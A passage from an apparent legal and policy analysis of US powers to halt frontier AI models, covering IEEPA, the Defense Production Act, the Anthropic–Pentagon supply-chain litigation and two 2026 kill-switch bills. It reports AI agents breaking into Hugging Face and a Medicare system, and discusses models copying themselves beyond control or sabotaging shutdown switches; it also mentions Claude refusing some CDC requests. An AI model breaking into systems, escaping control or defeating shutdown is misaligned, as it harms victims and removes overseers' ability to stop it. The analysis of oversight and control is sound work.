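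IEEPA would let a president cut off foreign customers, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. It gives the president no clear authority over an American company that serves Americans or trains a model in the United States. It also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and nobody knows whether a model's weights or answers count as such materials. According to the Harvard Law Review's essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order than the export rules.

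Trump made a much larger claim under the same Act in 2025, when he used IEEPA to impose tariffs on the theory that a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. The Supreme Court rejected that theory by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026). Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. The other three justices in the majority did not join that part, as TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* explains, so there is no majority for using the doctrine here.

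The tariff ruling leaves the power to block foreign transactions in place. An order barring foreigners from a model would fit the text of IEEPA much better than the tariffs did. A general scheme for approving American models would not fit as well, and the ruling gives companies a better argument against such a scheme.

Relief in the tariff case came slowly, however. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs, but they paused their decisions during the appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this kept the tariffs in effect until the Supreme Court ruled. Importers therefore spent months paying tariffs that the government had no legal power to impose. A model kept offline for that long would probably be obsolete by the time its developer won in court.

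### Industrial production and communications

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term that Congress has widened to include many civilian emergencies. President Biden used its information-gathering section in 2023 to require reports on the training and testing of powerful models, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. A president could not halt a model by requiring reports, but might learn from them sooner that a halt was necessary.

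Another part of the Act comes closer to a power to halt AI development. It lets the president "allocate" materials and facilities and require companies to put certain contracts first. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could in theory reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order a developer to give other work priority over a dangerous model. Such orders could cover training and internal use, which export controls mostly cannot. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and officials used the priority power during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of masks and ventilators. Using the Act to prevent production would be new. Congress last renewed the Act in 2019, through September 2025, so any later order would depend on an extension.

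The Act also allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects participants from antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could cover an agreement to pause, or to slow the growth of training runs. Such an agreement could help industry leaders who say they want to slow down together, but it would not bind a developer that refused to join.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 contains the most drastic power. It lets a president who declares a national emergency or a threat of war take over or shut down radio or wire communications, the emergency-powers scholar Elizabeth Goitein explained in an interview published by Michigan Public (2025). The section grew out of a 1912 law on seizing radio stations in wartime, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Presidents last used the wire power in the Second World War, when it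 covered telephones and telegrams, but it could arguably extend to the internet today.

The radio part covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a wide band of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this might describe most of the computers in a data centre, but it doubts that courts would agree. Even if they did, the president would be closing or seizing equipment, so an order aimed at one model could shut down everything else on the same machines. A 2026 analysis in Lawfare argues that neither IEEPA nor the Communications Act is a sound basis for vetting American models, because courts would likely reject such stretched readings. It also considers the Defense Production Act unlikely to be a stable basis.

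None of these laws fits the July break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model inside OpenAI's own tests. An export order on the weights would have kept some foreign employees away from the model, possibly including people who could have helped contain it, but it would not have stopped the tests. Officials could have tried to take the chips or close the data centre, but the agents would have kept running during the argument over whether a Korean War production law or a wartime radio power allowed it.

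### Would a dedicated statute reduce abuse?

Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and a process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei asked for such a power, along with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The argument is that officials who face a real danger will use whatever law is available, and if Congress wrote that law for another purpose, it will have the wrong safeguards. The test in the export statute is whether technology might reach a foreign adversary. The statute has no threshold for deaths or damage, no requirement that officials choose the mildest sufficient measure, and no procedure for customers who lose service.

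Stretching a statute to cover a problem it was not written for also makes abuse harder to recognise. A gap between the stated reason for an order and the real one is normally a sign of pretext. In June the legal ground was foreign military intelligence, while the actual dispute was about a jailbreak that an American company had reported. Even an honest official would have had to describe the problem in terms that fit the export rules, so a judge could infer little from the mismatch. If a law specifically covered the actual danger, the official would have to state that danger, and a court could compare the claim with the evidence.

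The objection is that a new statute would leave the old ones in force. An official who wanted to punish a company would choose the law with the fewest checks, which would still be the export statute. Trump's tariffs support this worry. Congress had already passed several laws that allowed tariffs under certain conditions. One of them, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, limits tariffs imposed under it to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Trump used IEEPA instead because it seemed to allow tariffs without those conditions.

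A dedicated law would still help somewhat. It would give a company a good argument that Congress did not intend officials to get the same result under a looser statute, and officials could no longer say they had no better tool. But the company would have to make that argument in court while its model was offline. A dedicated law would therefore probably keep honest officials from stretching older statutes, but it would do little to stop dishonest ones unless Congress also added an exclusivity clause barring the use of those statutes for this purpose. Even that clause would not cover a request like the one to OpenAI, which needed no statute.

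## Has the US government used its powers to punish an AI company?

In February 2026, more than three months before the export order, the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and from every company that does business with the military. A federal court in California ruled in August that this was illegal punishment for criticising the government. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower ban that the Pentagon had imposed under a different law, and found no retaliation.

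### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets on their own. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

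In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that Congress and the military, not a supplier, decide how to fight. The two sides exchanged polite emails and draft clauses for three months while arguing in the press.

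On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in another post. He ordered the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity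 with Anthropic. According to CGTN (2026), no American company had publicly received this designation before.

### Two statutes and a wider ban

The formal paperwork came the following week and cited two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered.

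The Pentagon also used section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). This law covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It normally gives the supplier some process before exclusion, with a shorter procedure for urgent cases. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company has 60 days to challenge a FASCSA order and must do so in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

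Hegseth's post went further than section 3252 allows. It would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails, which has nothing to do with military computer systems. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the post.

Contractors reacted to the designation before any court had acted. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that contractors did not know what to do about products they had already built with Claude's help. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

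### The government's defence

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so the military would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also argued that the company was seeking a veto over military decisions by insisting on limits stricter than the law.

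Michael cited several incidents in the memo and in later statements to the court. In one meeting, Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could phone to ask for an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael also complained that Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

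Some of this is a reasonable worry for a military customer. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, and the maker of this one had said openly that it should not do certain lawful things. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supports the Pentagon for this reason. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether a mission can go ahead.

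In court, the government argued that the dispute concerned contract terms and involved no protected speech. Even if speech was involved, it said, the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms silently. As evidence that the Pentagon was not punishing speech, the government said that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's public refusal. It also argued that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security, that a chance to appeal afterwards gave Anthropic enough process, and that any procedural mistakes were harmless. It asked the court not to take Hegseth's ban on contractors literally, because he had no power to impose it, and said other agencies had simply chosen different software.

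The government abandoned parts of this defence during the litigation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped claiming otherwise. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its distrust of Anthropic was the only remaining reason specific to the company. It still argued that Anthropic could hide something in a future version, though the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it.

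### How a court tests for retaliation

The First Amendment stops officials from punishing people for what they say, even by means that would otherwise be legal. A company claiming retaliation has to prove that:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government did something that would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak;
- the speech was a substantial motive for the government's action.

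If the company proves all this, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have. Suppose a mayor closes a restaurant whose owner has criticised her, and inspectors did find rats there. The city wins if it closes every restaurant with rats, but probably loses if it usually gives owners a week to clean up.

When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts use a more lenient test that weighs its interest in running its operations against the speaker's rights. The California court decided that this test did not apply, because barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. It added that Anthropic would have won under either test.

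The government can also violate the First Amendment by pressuring a company's business partners. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA claimed that New York's chief financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop working with it because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. The California court cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that an attack on business relationships involves no speech. Hegseth's ban was much more open than the pressure alleged in New York, since he publicly ordered the company's partners to stop working with it.

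### Two courts, two answers

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law reviewed | Section 3252, and the bans in both posts | FASCSA |
| Retaliation | Yes, for public criticism | No, the cause was refusal of a contract term |
| Is a hostile supplier required? | Yes | No |
| Skipped procedures | Serious errors | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld, two votes to one |

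In California, Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on the government's own words and on the timing. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons the company's risk had increased. The disputed restrictions had been in place for two years with no recorded security concern, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

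Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at openly refusing a contract term. Hegseth had merely asserted that no milder measure would work, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Lin also found a due process violation, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models if anyone had asked. But she rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

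The D.C. Circuit asked whether the exclusion was reasonable under FASCSA and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority found the concern reasonable, whether or not Anthropic meant harm, because a refusal during a real operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

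Lin had read the same incidents very differently. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. But even a fault that the supplier fixes shows that a model can refuse at a bad moment. These incidents may be enough to show that officials had a reasonable worry, but they are much weaker evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

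Because the two laws use different definitions, the D.C. Circuit could uphold its order without rejecting Lin's reading of section 3252. The courts did, however, disagree about whether the same facts showed retaliation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because it tied the penalty to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the ultimatum followed weeks of press coverage, and Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon contract term does not explain why the Treasury had to drop Claude or why a boot maker could not use it. The evidence of punishment therefore seems strong for the bans in the two posts and more doubtful for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

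### How long relief took

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 17 days after the filing and 27 days after the posts. She issued her final ruling five months later.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA order while it considered the case. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as accepting that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They issued their final decision 200 days after Anthropic sued.

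On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

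Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove them only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Lin's injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and related action by other agencies. The litigation has therefore greatly narrowed the punishment but has not restored Anthropic's position as a military supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. The same would be true of a halt order issued under two overlapping laws.

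### How officials could abuse a halt power

An official can issue a halt order on a pretext even when the danger is real. For example, she might shut down a model over a minor flaw that she would normally let the company repair, because its chief executive has criticised her. The Pentagon case shows some signs of pretext that a reviewer might look for. Officials announced their conclusion before the analysis, changed their explanation when the facts went against them, and imposed penalties far wider than the danger they described. They also kept trying to do business with the company they called a threat. Another sign of pretext in a halt order would be conditions for lifting it that do nothing to reduce the danger.

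Selective enforcement is harder to spot because every statement in the order may be true. If five models fail the same test and the official halts only one, a judge who examines that model alone will find good grounds for the order. The judge can detect the abuse only by comparing that model with the other four. In the Pentagon case, the government provided that comparison when it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. Reviewers of a halt order would need test results for competing models, which their developers would have little reason to volunteer.

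A halt can also help a favoured competitor, because customers who lose one model start looking for another within hours. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic, which shows how quickly an official decision can move business between the few companies that make frontier models. Neither court found that the Pentagon had acted to help OpenAI, and a customer that drops one supplier usually needs another. An official could also help a friendly company by not halting its dangerous model. Nobody would then have an order to challenge, and the public might not learn of the danger until somebody was hurt.

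### Threats that never become orders

An official who threatens a halt could ask a company to delay a release, change its political positions or give the government free computing power. The public knows about Hegseth's ultimatum largely because Anthropic refused and went to court, and if the company had accepted, outsiders would have seen only a new contract.

A company might give in even if it is certain that the order would be illegal. Let *q* be the chance that the official carries out the threat, *c* the company's daily loss under the order, and *T* the number of days before a court suspends it. If the company can't recover its losses and cares only about money, it will make any concession that costs less than

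$$q \times c \times T$$

Suppose an official threatens a halt that would cost a company 50 million dollars a day, and there is an even chance that the official will carry out the threat. If a court would take 27 days to act, as long as Anthropic waited after the posts, it would be worth conceding up to 675 million dollars to avoid the halt. If a court could act within two days, it would be worth conceding only up to 50 million. Fast review therefore weakens threats as well as orders, even though most threats never reach a court.

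Once the threat has worked, a court has very little to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can generally challenge only a final agency action, one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. A warning over the phone usually does neither. The official has written no findings for a judge to compare with the evidence, and she can describe the conversation as ordinary negotiation. The company has already made the concession and still depends on the official's goodwill.

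*Vullo* helps in some of these cases because coercion aimed at speech can violate the First Amendment even without a formal order. But the company must still be willing to sue and able to prove what the official said. The ruling is also much less useful if the official demands something unrelated to speech, such as computing power or a delayed release.

Lin treated Hegseth's ban on contractors as a final action, although it was only a social media post. Hegseth had written it as an order with immediate effect and called the decision final. An official who made the same demand in private and left the consequences vague would probably escape review.

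### From a procurement ban to a halt order

The Pentagon was deciding what the military would buy. It never claimed that Claude was about to cause mass harm, and Anthropic could still sell to the public. The case therefore can't show how a court would treat an order against a model that officials call an imminent danger.

In a halt case, the government would lose one of its better arguments, that a customer is free to choose its suppliers, because a halt restricts what everyone else may use. Officials would also have to point to a danger in the model itself, ideally with test results that others could repeat, whereas a judge can't test whether the Pentagon really distrusts a supplier.

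But the government could claim real urgency. Lin found a due process violation partly because nothing had prevented the Pentagon from giving Anthropic a hearing first. The Constitution allows officials to act before a hearing in a real emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. A judge who in April put a military conflict above one company's losses would probably be even more reluctant to suspend an order that officials say is preventing thousands of deaths.

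Trump and Hegseth also made Anthropic's case unusually easy to prove by publishing insults alongside their orders. A more careful official would write only about the danger, so retaliation will probably be harder to detect in most cases than the California ruling suggests.

Section 3252 required consultation, written findings and an explanation to Congress, but none of these internal safeguards delayed Hegseth by more than a few days. His letters to six committees were identical and left out the required discussion of milder measures, and Congress did not ask for more. Only a judge stopped the measures against Anthropic, and the company could wait 17 days for her ruling because most of its business continued. A company whose main model was offline might not be able to wait that long.

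## What powers would the American bills of 2026 create?

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would give a cabinet secretary an explicit power to halt an AI model. Every order under the FRONTIER Act would expire, but a company generally could not challenge a provisional order in court while it was in force. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court straight away, but an order might never expire.

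### Provisional and final orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could therefore stop a training run or an internal test, which the export order of June 2026 could not have done.

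The secretary must begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the danger exists. Before issuing it, she must notify the company and give it a chance to fix the fault and to be heard. She may skip this step if the danger is too close to allow it, but she must then explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and offer the chance to fix the fault promptly afterwards. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so an hour might be enough.

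A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model restricted for longer, the secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is in force, with a written finding that states the facts and her main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. She can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Both kinds of order can be narrow. The secretary could bar particular customers or uses, or forbid the use of a model only while a named safeguard is missing. Although the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require her to choose the mildest effective measure, she must lift an order to the extent that the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could use this duty to challenge any restriction broader than the danger.

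### One order from March to October

Suppose a company is using an unreleased model for its own research. In late February 2027, the IVO that assesses the company finds that agents running on the model have repeatedly broken into the control networks of electricity suppliers. It concludes that the risk is imminent and, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, then has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The secretary decides there is no time to give notice and orders the company to stop all use of the model.

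| Date (2027) | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | |
| 3 March | The company applies for a hearing | 10 days after service (11 March) |
| 4 March | Four congressional committees receive the order and the reason for skipping notice | 3 days after the order |
| 2 April | The secretary rules against the company | 30 days after the application |
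| 8 April | She issues a final order | 7 days after her ruling (9 April) |
| 12 April | The company sues in Washington | |
| 22 April | The court sets a timetable for the case | 10 days after the company sues |
| 10 May | The company has fixed the fault and applies to have the order lifted | |
| 24 May | The secretary grants or refuses the application | 14 days after she receives it |
| 7 July | The final order lapses unless she has renewed it | 90 days after issue |
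| 5 October | A renewal of the maximum length lapses | 90 more days |

If the company had not asked for a hearing, the secretary could have issued the final order on 12 March, and the company could have sued that day. A company that wants to reach a judge quickly might therefore skip the hearing. But this is risky, because the secretary could instead wait until the provisional order was about to lapse on 15 April.

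The deadlines also put some pressure on the secretary to rule. If the company asks for a hearing and she never rules, the provisional order still lapses on 15 April, and she cannot replace it with a final order without a ruling. She cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

At the hearing, the company would receive all the information the secretary had relied on, and she would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. However, she or an officer she appoints would run the hearing, and she would decide the outcome. An honest secretary might discover a mistake this way, but one who had acted on a pretext could uphold her own order.

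The company can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the order must state from the start the criteria for lifting it. The company would know on 1 March what it had to repair. If the secretary later asked for free computing power as well as a working fix, the company could point out that this was not among her criteria. Anthropic had no such list in June. But section 8 does not prevent the secretary from writing vague criteria, which would weaken this protection.

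If the company kept using the model, it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If obeying the order meant losing $50 million a day, the invented figure used in earlier examples, paying one such penalty a day would be cheaper. The criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The attorney general could also ask a court to compel compliance, and the court would have to do so without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm.

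### How a provisional order could escape the courts

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court may review or suspend a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. She could therefore halt a model for 45 days, let the order expire without issuing a final one, and never have to defend her evidence before a judge. A single provisional order would be long enough to repeat the June controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days and ended before any court had ruled on them.

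The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception may not cover a company in a position like Anthropic's in its case against the Pentagon. Such a company might accept that the law is valid and complain only that the secretary had used it to punish criticism. A judge might hear the complaint anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing constitutional claims. But the company would first have to argue that the court could hear the case, and its model would be offline in the meantime.

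The bar on early review also makes the threat of a halt more powerful. The earlier calculation assumed an even chance of a halt costing the company $50 million a day. A company that expected a court to act after 27 days would concede up to $675 million to avoid that risk. If it expected to wait 45 days, it would concede up to $1.125 billion.

A reasonable argument for keeping courts out at first is that a judge with a day to read an unfamiliar technical file might suspend an order against a real danger, and the harm could be irreversible. The 45-day limit and the hearing are meant to protect the company in the meantime. But a company can lose a product launch in 45 days, and during that time only the person who issued the order can lift it.

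A final order would get much better scrutiny than the June export letter did. The federal district court in Washington could set it aside as arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, the ordinary claim that the export statute rules out. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspended it. The court would have to handle the case as fast as possible, but the bill sets a deadline only for setting the timetable, not for the judgment.

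Two other gaps would help a secretary who wanted to avoid scrutiny. Before making the finding for a final order, she must prepare a technical assessment that applies her department's published methods, but only if it has published any, and Section 8 doesn't require her to publish them. She must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order affected only a company's internal use, the public might not hear about it for weeks.

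The congressional committees would receive every order within three days, along with any technical assessment. The secretary would also have to report to them at least twice a year on how she had used the power, but Congress would not vote on the orders. If the committees suspected that an order was a pretext, they could ask questions or hold hearings, but Congress would have to pass a new law to end it against the secretary's will.

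### The November rewrite

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. She released a new section-by-section summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main change is to preemption, the rule that federal law can override state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

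Citing Politico, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two further changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

None of the changes they describe concerns emergency orders, so the July text of section 8 remains the only complete version of that power. More reporting could still make the power more useful, because in both OpenAI incidents most of the delay came before any official knew something was wrong.

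### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar. It would cover them only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. It would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

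The revenue test could exempt a new model, which has no revenue from the previous year, during the first weeks after release, when people are most likely to discover what it can do. If the Act had been in force in June 2026 and officials had counted each model separately, it could not have applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 before January 2027. Officials might avoid this by treating all of a company's models as one system. The homeland security secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. He could use those updates to close the gap, but also to cover companies that Congress had never considered.

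Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop running the model;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention stopping a training run, though a broad reading of "shut down" might include it.

Companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This deadline would have helped in the Medicare case, if the Act had covered OpenAI's internal agent. OpenAI had recorded that break-in by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. The deadline would have been too late to help Hugging Face. Even if the agents' seizure of an internal server on 5 July had counted as an incident, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July to report it, a week after the attack ended.

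The homeland security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a serious incident had already occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows orders based on a forecast. The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then inspect its records or premises to verify compliance.

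The Act sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the secretary to review the evidence again, to state what the company must fix, or to lift the order once the danger has passed. The company has 48 hours to ask him to reconsider. He then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The Act gives the company no right to a hearing on the order or to see the evidence.

A company's main protection under the AI Kill Switch Act is review by the D.C. Circuit. The company has 60 days to ask the court to review an order, and it apparently does not have to wait for the secretary's answer first. That is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, but the AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the court's decision, and the same court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. Once the 60 days have passed, a company that has repaired its model has no special route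 back to court. It could ask the secretary to lift the order and sue under general administrative law if he refused, but that would probably be slow and uncertain.

The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. There are no criminal penalties. The secretary must send Congress a report on each order, but the Act doesn't set a deadline.

For an official who wanted to punish a company, the FRONTIER Act would suit a short halt timed to spoil a product launch, because the order could lapse before a judge saw it. The AI Kill Switch Act would suit a long halt, if the official could point to an incident and persuade the court that the order was lawful when he issued it.

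| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Running of the model and access to it; training unclear |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Hearing | Before the secretary, who rules within 30 days of a request | None; the secretary reconsiders on request within 5 days |
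| Court | District court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Role of Congress | Receives the order within 3 days; no vote | Receives a report, with no deadline; no vote |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison | $20 million per day |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

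Neither emergency procedure offers compensation to a company, or to its customers, if an order turns out to have been wrong.

### Would a kill switch stop a rogue system?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the magazine *Reason* object that a mandated kill switch is a hasty response and will not stop a rogue system.

The charge of haste is partly unfair. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI's announcement. The sponsors therefore could not have written it in response to either company's public statements.

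The text does show some signs of hasty drafting, though. The department would have to issue binding rules on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment, but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down. Companies might therefore have to build the capability before they received the technical guidance. The lack of an end date for orders also looks more like an oversight than a choice, since an order could outlast the danger even if every official acted in good faith.

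A shutdown switch is useful while a model is still running on computers its developer controls. In the Hugging Face case, the models were still running in OpenAI's own test, and staff could stop them there. The objection that a switch won't stop a rogue system is right about a model that has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. A switch would also be less reliable against a model that interfered with it. The AI Kill Switch Act counts such sabotage as an incident that justifies an order, but an order to shut down might not help much if the model had already defeated the switch.

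More seriously, the Act might not have applied to the July break-in at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, whereas the break-in began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Officials could reply that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, because the Act defines red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as happening in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had plainly lost control of the test. But that argument would not extend the Act to the unreleased research model that nearly all the agents were running on.

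Lieu calls his bill "a common sense idea", Broadband Breakfast reports, but that description does not answer the technical objection. He could make a better case by pointing to June, when Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreign users. If companies had to build selective controls in advance, officials could issue a narrow order and expect it to stay narrow. The Act does not mention nationality, but a company that can suspend particular accounts or patterns of use is much less likely to need a total shutdown. Hospitals and other customers would benefit from these controls even if no model ever went rogue.

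### The SAFE AI Act outline and California's plan

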